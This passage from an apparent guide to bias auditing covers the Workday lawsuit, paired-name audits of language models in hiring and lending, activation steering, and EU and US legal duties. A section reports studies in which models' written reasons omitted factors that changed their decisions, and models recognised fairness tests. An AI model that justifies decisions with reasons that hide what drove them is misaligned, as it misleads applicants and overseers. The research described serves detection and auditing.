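The rule also has to cover inconclusive evidence. Amsterdam required certainty that the model wouldn't discriminate, which no pilot could provide, because a finite sample leaves a margin of error even when the measured gap is zero. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the team could have used about 12 more months of testing. A rule agreed beforehand could have allowed more testing if the bias results were inconclusive, but only if the model was also effective. By Lighthouse Reports' figures it was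 not, so the city had good reason to stop even without proof of discrimination.

The company should also test whatever it would go back to if it withdrew the model. An earlier version of the model may show the same drift, and a manual process may be biased or short of staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described the city's choice as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

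Withdrawing a faulty model doesn't help people who were already refused or investigated because of it. The company should reopen the decisions made while the fault lasted, which it can do only if it kept the model version, inputs, score and final decision for each case.

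## Testing bought systems and language models

Many companies rent a model from a vendor instead of building one. They submit an application and get back a score, usually without seeing the training data, the features or the calculation. Without that access, they can't trace labels or retrain the model, but they can still test its results.

### What a buyer can test

The buyer can start by asking the vendor for results by group, though totals across all the vendor's customers can hide differences between groups for a particular type of job. Suppose a hiring tool has scored 10,000 men and 10,000 women and recommended 5,000 of each. Of these, 500 men and 500 women applied for warehouse jobs, and the tool recommended 300 of those men and 200 of those women. A warehouse company that saw only the totals would expect the tool to recommend men and women at equal rates, but would get 60% for men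 and 40% for women. It should ask for results on people comparable to its own applicants, with the size of each group, the threshold and the model version. The vendor still chooses which customers and dates to include, and its figures can't show how the tool performs with the buyer's settings.

The buyer can also run its own past cases through the tool. A lender could submit old applications and compare the scores with what customers repaid. This tests the tool on people like the lender's own customers, but it can't show whether the scores are accurate for applicants the lender refused. An employer that compares the scores with its managers' old ratings may learn only that the tool reproduces the managers' prejudices. And if the vendor trained the tool on the same records, the tool will look more accurate than it is.

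A matched-pair test uses two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a club. Economists have long tested human employers this way by sending them fictitious applications. The test needs no outcome data. It shows whether the signal itself changes the result, but not whether a neutral rule disadvantages a group. A tool that marks down career breaks will pass if only the name changes from "John" to "Joan", even if it rejects many more women than men. To find this disparity, the buyer has to compare results across groups of its real applicants.

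These tests need the vendor's cooperation, so the buyer should negotiate them before it signs. Fisher Phillips, an American employment law firm, advises employers to audit their vendors and ask for documentation. A contract can also let the buyer submit artificial applicants and require the vendor to supply the score and model version for every case. It can require notice of updates early enough for the buyer to retest. If the vendor builds on another company's model, the notice should cover changes to that model too.

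A buyer learns nothing from its contractual rights until it exercises them, and a vendor may not report a change that it considers minor. The buyer can keep a few hundred test cases and rerun them every month. If many more answers change than usual, the system has probably changed.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over a bought system is against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley and the applicants who joined him argue that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women,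 people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its tools discriminate.

Workday's customers do the hiring, so the applicants needed a legal reason to hold the vendor responsible. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the applicants' argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, since they had allegedly given it the traditional work of advancing and rejecting candidates. Under this theory, the vendor is also a possible defendant, and employers keep their own duties.

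In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other people who might want to join the age claim. The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but the court pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court said a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation.

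At that stage the applicants needed only plausible allegations, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described as a "low bar". To prove disparate impact, they must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity.

Workday then argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). Her ruling interpreted the law and did not evaluate the tools. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up its effect as "not much, carry on", because a court deciding a motion to dismiss considers only whether the claim would be valid if the allegations were true.

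*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a further ruling Lin made in June 2026. She let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers'. Lin also let one applicant argue that the tools screen out people with health conditions through proxies such as medical leave. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023), a running record of the case, reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age-law ruling immediately.

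Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would be a good defense against intentional discrimination, a claim the court has already rejected, but it is weaker against a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage a group through proxies without identifying anyone's race or age.

In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, and that employers decide whom to reject. Workday also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different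 data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because these applicants joined a lawsuit about rejection. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with a feature on and with it off. But the records Workday handed over contain no ages, and the applicants' expert didn't analyse age.

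An employer can avoid the same gap in its own records by keeping each applicant's score, the tool that produced it, the person who made the final decision and, where the law allows, the applicant's demographic group. A biased tool can still affect the outcome when a manager makes the final decision, because people often follow biased recommendations.

A second Californian lawsuit, against Eightfold AI, is about undisclosed reports on applicants, who can't correct mistakes in a report they don't know exists. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources, without applicants' knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by "likelihood of success".

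### A matched-pair test, worked through

Some hiring tools now use large language models to score or summarise applicants. Outside researchers can pay to use many of the same models, which makes them easier to audit than a vendor's private scoring tool.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 6,006 real American job postings. They made up four pairs of candidates for each posting. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The models received one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that candidate should get a phone interview.

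GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave the same answer for both candidates in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Its answer was yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs with different answers, because the others provide no evidence of a preference. If b and c are the numbers of pairs favouring each group, the statistic is:

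(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The test statistic here is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this gap is almost certainly real. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion after accounting for each posting supplying four pairs.

A buyer that sent only 500 pairs to the same model might find 20 favouring the White-named candidate and 9 favouring the Black-named one. The gap would be 2.2 points, slightly larger than before, but the statistic would be only 3.4, which doesn't rule out chance. If the buyer sent 1,000 pairs and found 40 favouring the White-named candidate and 18 the Black-named one, the statistic would be 7.6. A small test that finds no statistically significant gap is therefore poor evidence that a tool is fair.

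### Audits that disagree

Newer models didn't repeat GPT-3.5-turbo's pattern. None of the models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names or men. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. These are four of Gao and colleagues' results:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
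| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black-sounding names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave may explain the reversal, but they didn't test this. A preference for either group is unequal treatment. The results also show why a buyer needs to be told about updates, since an audit of one version may be wrong about the next, even about which group the model favors.

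Another audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage for men. It used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

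The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different descriptions as well as different names and pronouns. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The researchers therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with four models and both roles, using the same descriptions for men and women. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations. Where that effect was clear, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

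Gao's and Keita's results can both be right because choosing people to interview and estimating pay are different tasks. A model may select women for interviews more often than men and still suggest lower salaries for them. A company should test every output it uses, even if one shows no bias.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found little difference in how five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, treated different groups of people. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job, loan and emergency-room cases. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-sounding names got ratings 0.05 points higher on average, a difference too small to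 be significant after that adjustment.

These results don't fully rule out bias in the models. The audit used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and names were the only signal of race and gender. For rankings, it could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but only in hiring. In lending and emergency care, it could have missed a penalty that large.

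Vohra and Ravikiran also show that testing a model with applications that differ only in name can fail to reveal bias. The models ranked four such applications equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually said it was a fairness test. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed. Equal ranking is the right answer for otherwise identical applications, so it can't show how the models would rank different people who are closely matched. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, rotating the names so that each group had its share of strong and weak ones. In these rankings, candidates gained about as much from being first on the list as from any difference in race or gender. A company that uses a language model to rank people should shuffle the list and repeat the ranking.

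Changing the name on a résumé can affect a model's output without favouring any group overall. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. A simulated hiring process that used the summaries became less stable without consistently harming one group.

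An audit that measures only the average gap could miss individual decisions that depend on the name. Suppose that changing the name reverses the decision for 100 of 1,000 applicants, 50 in each direction. The average gap is zero, even though one decision in ten changed. Some of those reversals may be random, so the buyer should also submit identical applications twice. If 20 of 1,000 identical pairs get different decisions, randomness explains only about a fifth of the 100 reversals.

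### Anti-bias prompts and changes inside the model

The simplest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether it still worked when the request looked more like real hiring. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

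The gaps were small with simple requests. The researchers then added details such as the employer's name, the location, a description of company culture from a public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, simple requests, so the newer models they tested might also behave differently in a real hiring system. A buyer should test the complete prompt it will use, including its own job descriptions.

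Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. This alone produced a racial gap. Mobley's résumé also lists Morehouse, and his side argues that Workday's tools could have used it as a sign of his race.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. While the model read a new résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along each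 direction:

new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, v·u is the résumé's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about White people average −1 on the race direction and texts about Black people average 3, the midpoint is 1. Every résumé is then moved to 1 on that direction, and the part of its activations perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

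This worked much better than the instructions. Gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, even when the college was the only clue to a candidate's race. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for models in the Gemma-3 family. The hiring tests used only résumés from information technology, so other occupations need their own tests. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. Such a company can ask the vendor whether it has tried something similar and request the results.

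### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

A language model can also write a reason for each decision, but that reason may not be what led to the decision. The model produces it like any other text, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. If the text so far contains a loan refusal, a remark about debt is a likely continuation, whether or not debt affected the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer but still leave out other things that influenced it.

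In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic test for such omissions. One language model reads a sample of cases and suggests factors that might affect the decisions. Software then writes two versions of each case, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it, and submits both to the model under test. McNemar's test shows whether the factor changes the decisions. Another language model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. The factor counts as hidden if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of those cases.

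The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found at least one hidden factor in all seven. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, or about 92 more approvals in 2,500 applications. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but said in the approval that good credit outweighed them.

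Every hidden effect of gender favoured women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority groups. The method also found factors that a test using only names would miss. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate for loan applications was 4.4 percentage points higher when the writing was formal and 4.8 points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English. These preferences could disadvantage immigrants who would repay their loans.

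To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors. The method caught 85% of the planted biases. However, the method can find only factors that the first language model suggests, and some rewritten cases may change more than the intended factor. A hidden factor isn't necessarily unfair, so a person still has to judge whether it should affect the decision.

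More open reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's decisions fairer. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok therefore had fewer hidden biases, but some of the factors that appeared in its responses still changed its decisions.

Written reasoning may still reduce bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of 3 to 5 points, while Karvonen and Marks found effects of 6 to 12 on the same set of résumés. The smaller effects are consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that models were less biased when they reasoned before answering. But Karvonen and Marks also found that reading the reasoning didn't reveal the remaining bias, because the models justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

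Language models also give unreliable answers to general questions about how they use their inputs. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether each numerical feature had a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP values from 250 cases per task. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time.

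| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The models often got even their most important features wrong. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the features' names, since words such as "profit" suggest a particular effect regardless of how the model uses the numbers. They propose replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this problem.

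These figures are a poor guide to today's best models, which are far larger. The four models also predicted badly, in some cases worse than chance, and the questions were about features in general rather than one person's result. SHAP values also have faults, so some disagreements may not be the language model's mistake. Arcuschin and colleagues changed the factors directly and used larger models, so their results are stronger evidence against relying on stated reasons.

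A company can estimate SHAP values for a rented language model because it only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs. In AlMarri and colleagues' loan task, this took about 440 requests per applicant. A lender can check a single reason the model gives with fewer requests by changing that input and rerunning the model, though it should run both versions several times in case the answers vary.

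## Legal duties to test, document and explain

Much of the testing described so far is voluntary. As of December 2026, the law requires some of it, depending on the country, the decision and the type of loan. The European Union adopted detailed testing duties, then postponed most of them. In the United States, federal agencies are abandoning one of the main legal reasons to test, though states and private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

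### Testing under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A company that develops such a system is its provider and one that uses it is a deployer, so a bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider must also record its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which would include treating cost as a measure of medical need. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so the provider has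 to choose both and defend the choice.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as employment and access to essential services, including credit, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick, another law firm, adds in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that a system already on the market by then falls under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell an untested hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it did not substantially modify the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

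The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and says the changes don't reduce protection. According to the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026), many civil society organisations disagree that the changes are only a technical simplification. Existing European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, whether or not a decision involves AI.

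To compare groups, a company needs to know who belongs to them. European privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. (Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary privacy rules cover them.) The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

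- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
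- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Deployers and providers of other AI systems can use the same permission for biases likely to cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to test for them. The European Commission had proposed a looser standard of necessity, but Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament insisted on "strictly necessary".

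A lender measuring its own approval gap should be able to meet the first condition, since synthetic records can't show how it treated real applicants. The ban on sharing is harder to work with, because an outside auditor may have to send code for the company to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam, and trust the totals it returns. The deletion requirement also makes monitoring harder, because a company that has corrected a gap and deleted the ethnicity data will need a new sample to find out whether the gap has returned.

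Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, then send the results to a regulator. Private employers that provide no public services don't have to do this for a hiring tool.

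### Disparate impact in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B. From 1977 the regulation recognised an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability, which gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models.

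The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the rule, quotes the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Using a proxy can still violate the regulation, but only if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. If the example lender made car loans, its approval rates of 76% and 52% would no longer be enough to start a disparate-impact case under Regulation B.

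The CFPB mainly argues that the Act's text covers only intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) agrees that earlier theories of liability often went beyond the Act's clear language. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims, and later amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test.

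Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The publication expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that suit for NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs. Borrowers can also sue under the Act and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

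Disparate-impact liability survives elsewhere:

| Decision | Federal law | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity loan | Liability under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 | Liability in several states |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | None under Regulation B, while the lawsuits continue | Liability in some states |
| Hiring or promotion | Liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Liability in several states |

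For credit, NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, including in lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that operates nationally therefore still has reason to test every product.

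Federal enforcement has weakened even where the statutes haven't changed. The housing department has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that repeal would leave the Fair Housing Act's protections in place but could make them harder to enforce. In employment, the EEOC told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). People whose cases it closed received letters allowing them to sue on their own.

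In a June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) found the agency's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute. The firm adds that if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, employers would lose a safe harbour for selection tests they had validated, meaning shown by accepted methods to be related to the job, but would still face liability under the statute.

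American lenders also have trouble getting the data they need to test for bias. Regulation B requires mortgage lenders to ask about race and sex but generally forbids other lenders to do so, with an exception for certain self-tests. The CFPB left those provisions unchanged. A car lender therefore usually has to infer its applicants' race, which introduces errors.

### New York City's hiring audits

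New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is one of the few laws that require a numerical bias audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before use. The auditor compares either selection rates or the rates at which people score above the median, by sex, race and ethnicity, and the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

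The law doesn't set an acceptable ratio or require the employer to act on a bad result. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The study couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer might have no tool that the law covers.

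The New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The review didn't examine whether the law had changed whom employers hired.

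### What an explanation has to contain

An American lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's 2026 rule didn't change this. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

A feature attribution can support an adverse action notice if the lender sets it up properly. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, reasons from a credit-scoring system must relate to factors the system actually scored, which favours interventional Shapley values over conditional ones. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Two lawful notices for the same person could therefore give different reasons.

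Regulation B doesn't require a lender to say how the applicant could get approved. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason even if it doesn't tell the applicant how many more years they need. American employers have no comparable general duty under federal law to give rejected candidates a reason.

European law requires more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a significant, fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

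The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

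The court suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. A list of Shapley values alone would probably not be enough, because it can't reliably show how changing an input would change the model's output. The lender should rerun the model with changed inputs and report the result. A scorecard would make this easy, but the lender would still have to explain the points in plain language.

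Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A feature attribution describes only the score. If a loan officer saw a score of 0.78, checked the applicant's payslips and then refused the loan, the explanation should also cover the threshold, the payslip check and why the officer agreed with the model.

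It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in that chapter. The right may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The earlier law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions. After an adverse decision, a company must explain the technology's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. As with Article 86, an attribution would supply only part of the explanation.

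| Law | What the company must explain | Is a feature attribution enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The specific main reasons for refusing credit | Usually, if it is accurate and the lender turns it into clear statements |
| GDPR | How it used the person's data to reach the result | Probably not, without tests of what would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because it leaves out what people did with the score |
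| Colorado SB 26-189 | The technology's role in an adverse decision | No, for the same reason |

### Datasheets, model cards and bank guidance

Two kinds of voluntary document cover much of what an outsider would want to know. Gebru and colleagues proposed the first, datasheets for datasets, in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what each record represents, how the data was collected and labelled, what they removed, and which uses would be unsuitable. A datasheet for the health algorithm's training data could have recorded that the label was cost and that cost depends on access to care.

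Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card states a model's intended use, the data used to train and test it, and its results for different groups and combinations of groups. Its value depends on the detail, because readers can check a statement like "approved 420 of 600 good payers in group B, compared with 700 of 800 in group A" but not one like "tested for fairness".

The AI Act will require similar information for high-risk systems. Providers must write technical documentation that lets regulators assess whether a system complies, and keep it for ten years. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a lender, which often doesn't know for a year or more whether a loan was a mistake. Regulation B requires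 American lenders to keep most consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months.

American banks have longer experience with model documentation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to have competent people who had not built a model challenge it. Those reviewers would check the theory behind the model, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes. Banks also had to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. The guidance also covered models from vendors.

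In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank that uses a language model to write refusal notices must still give accurate reasons under Regulation B. Both versions of the guidance focus mainly on losses from bad models, so a credit model could satisfy a bank's validators and still produce a large disparity between groups.

### Whether these duties do more than produce paperwork

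Critics argue that such duties are expensive and can push companies to discriminate in other ways. The Mortgage Bankers Association made this case when it sued in September 2026 to block a New Jersey rule on disparate impact (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets people challenge a lender using national or census figures instead of data on its own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, the lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. According to the association, the safest response would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No court has ruled on these claims. The Justice Department makes a similar argument against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, which it says pressured employers to discriminate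 by race.

The objection is stronger against group-specific thresholds than against a search for less discriminatory models, because the search ends in one rule that applies to every applicant. A court might still object if a lender chose a model purely for its racial results. A lender can reduce that risk by recording its accuracy limit and business reasons before it compares the models.

Supporters of testing duties reply that companies seldom look for disparities without a reason to. Upstart's case partly supports them, because outside pressure led to the testing that found a low approval ratio for Black applicants. However, the public reports don't show whether the testing helped those applicants.

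New York City's experience supports the critics, but mostly in their case against a law that defines its terms loosely, requires no response and is rarely enforced. It can't show what would happen if employers had to justify a large gap or look for an alternative. Counting published audits can't settle the question either. A better study would compare hiring or lending disparities before and after a duty took effect, with similar companies outside the law as a control group.

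A duty to test is probably more effective when a bad result has consequences. Disparate-impact liability creates those consequences, because a plaintiff can ask why a lender kept a model when a fairer one would have served the same purpose. It also gives companies a reason not to keep records, since evidence of a rejected alternative could help the plaintiff. Some companies have lawyers direct the tests so that the results stay confidential. But a company can't ask outsiders to trust results it keeps secret, and without records it will struggle to justify its choice of model.

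### An evidence file that an outsider could check

The file should let a regulator, buyer or auditor repeat the company's main calculations. For the example lender, it might contain the following:

| What the file contains | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the model, the definition of default, and a datasheet | Trace a sample of labels back to the original payment records |
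| The exact model, threshold and software versions, with saved inputs and decisions | Run past applications again and compare the decisions |
| Counts of decisions and outcomes for each group, with margins of error and the date on which the lender set its limits | Recalculate the rates, and confirm that the limits came before the results |
| Every alternative model tried, including its accuracy, its disparities and the reason for rejecting it | Retrain one or two of them and look for obvious options that are missing |
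| Refusal notices, with the baseline, seed and other explanation settings | Change the stated factors and see how the score responds |
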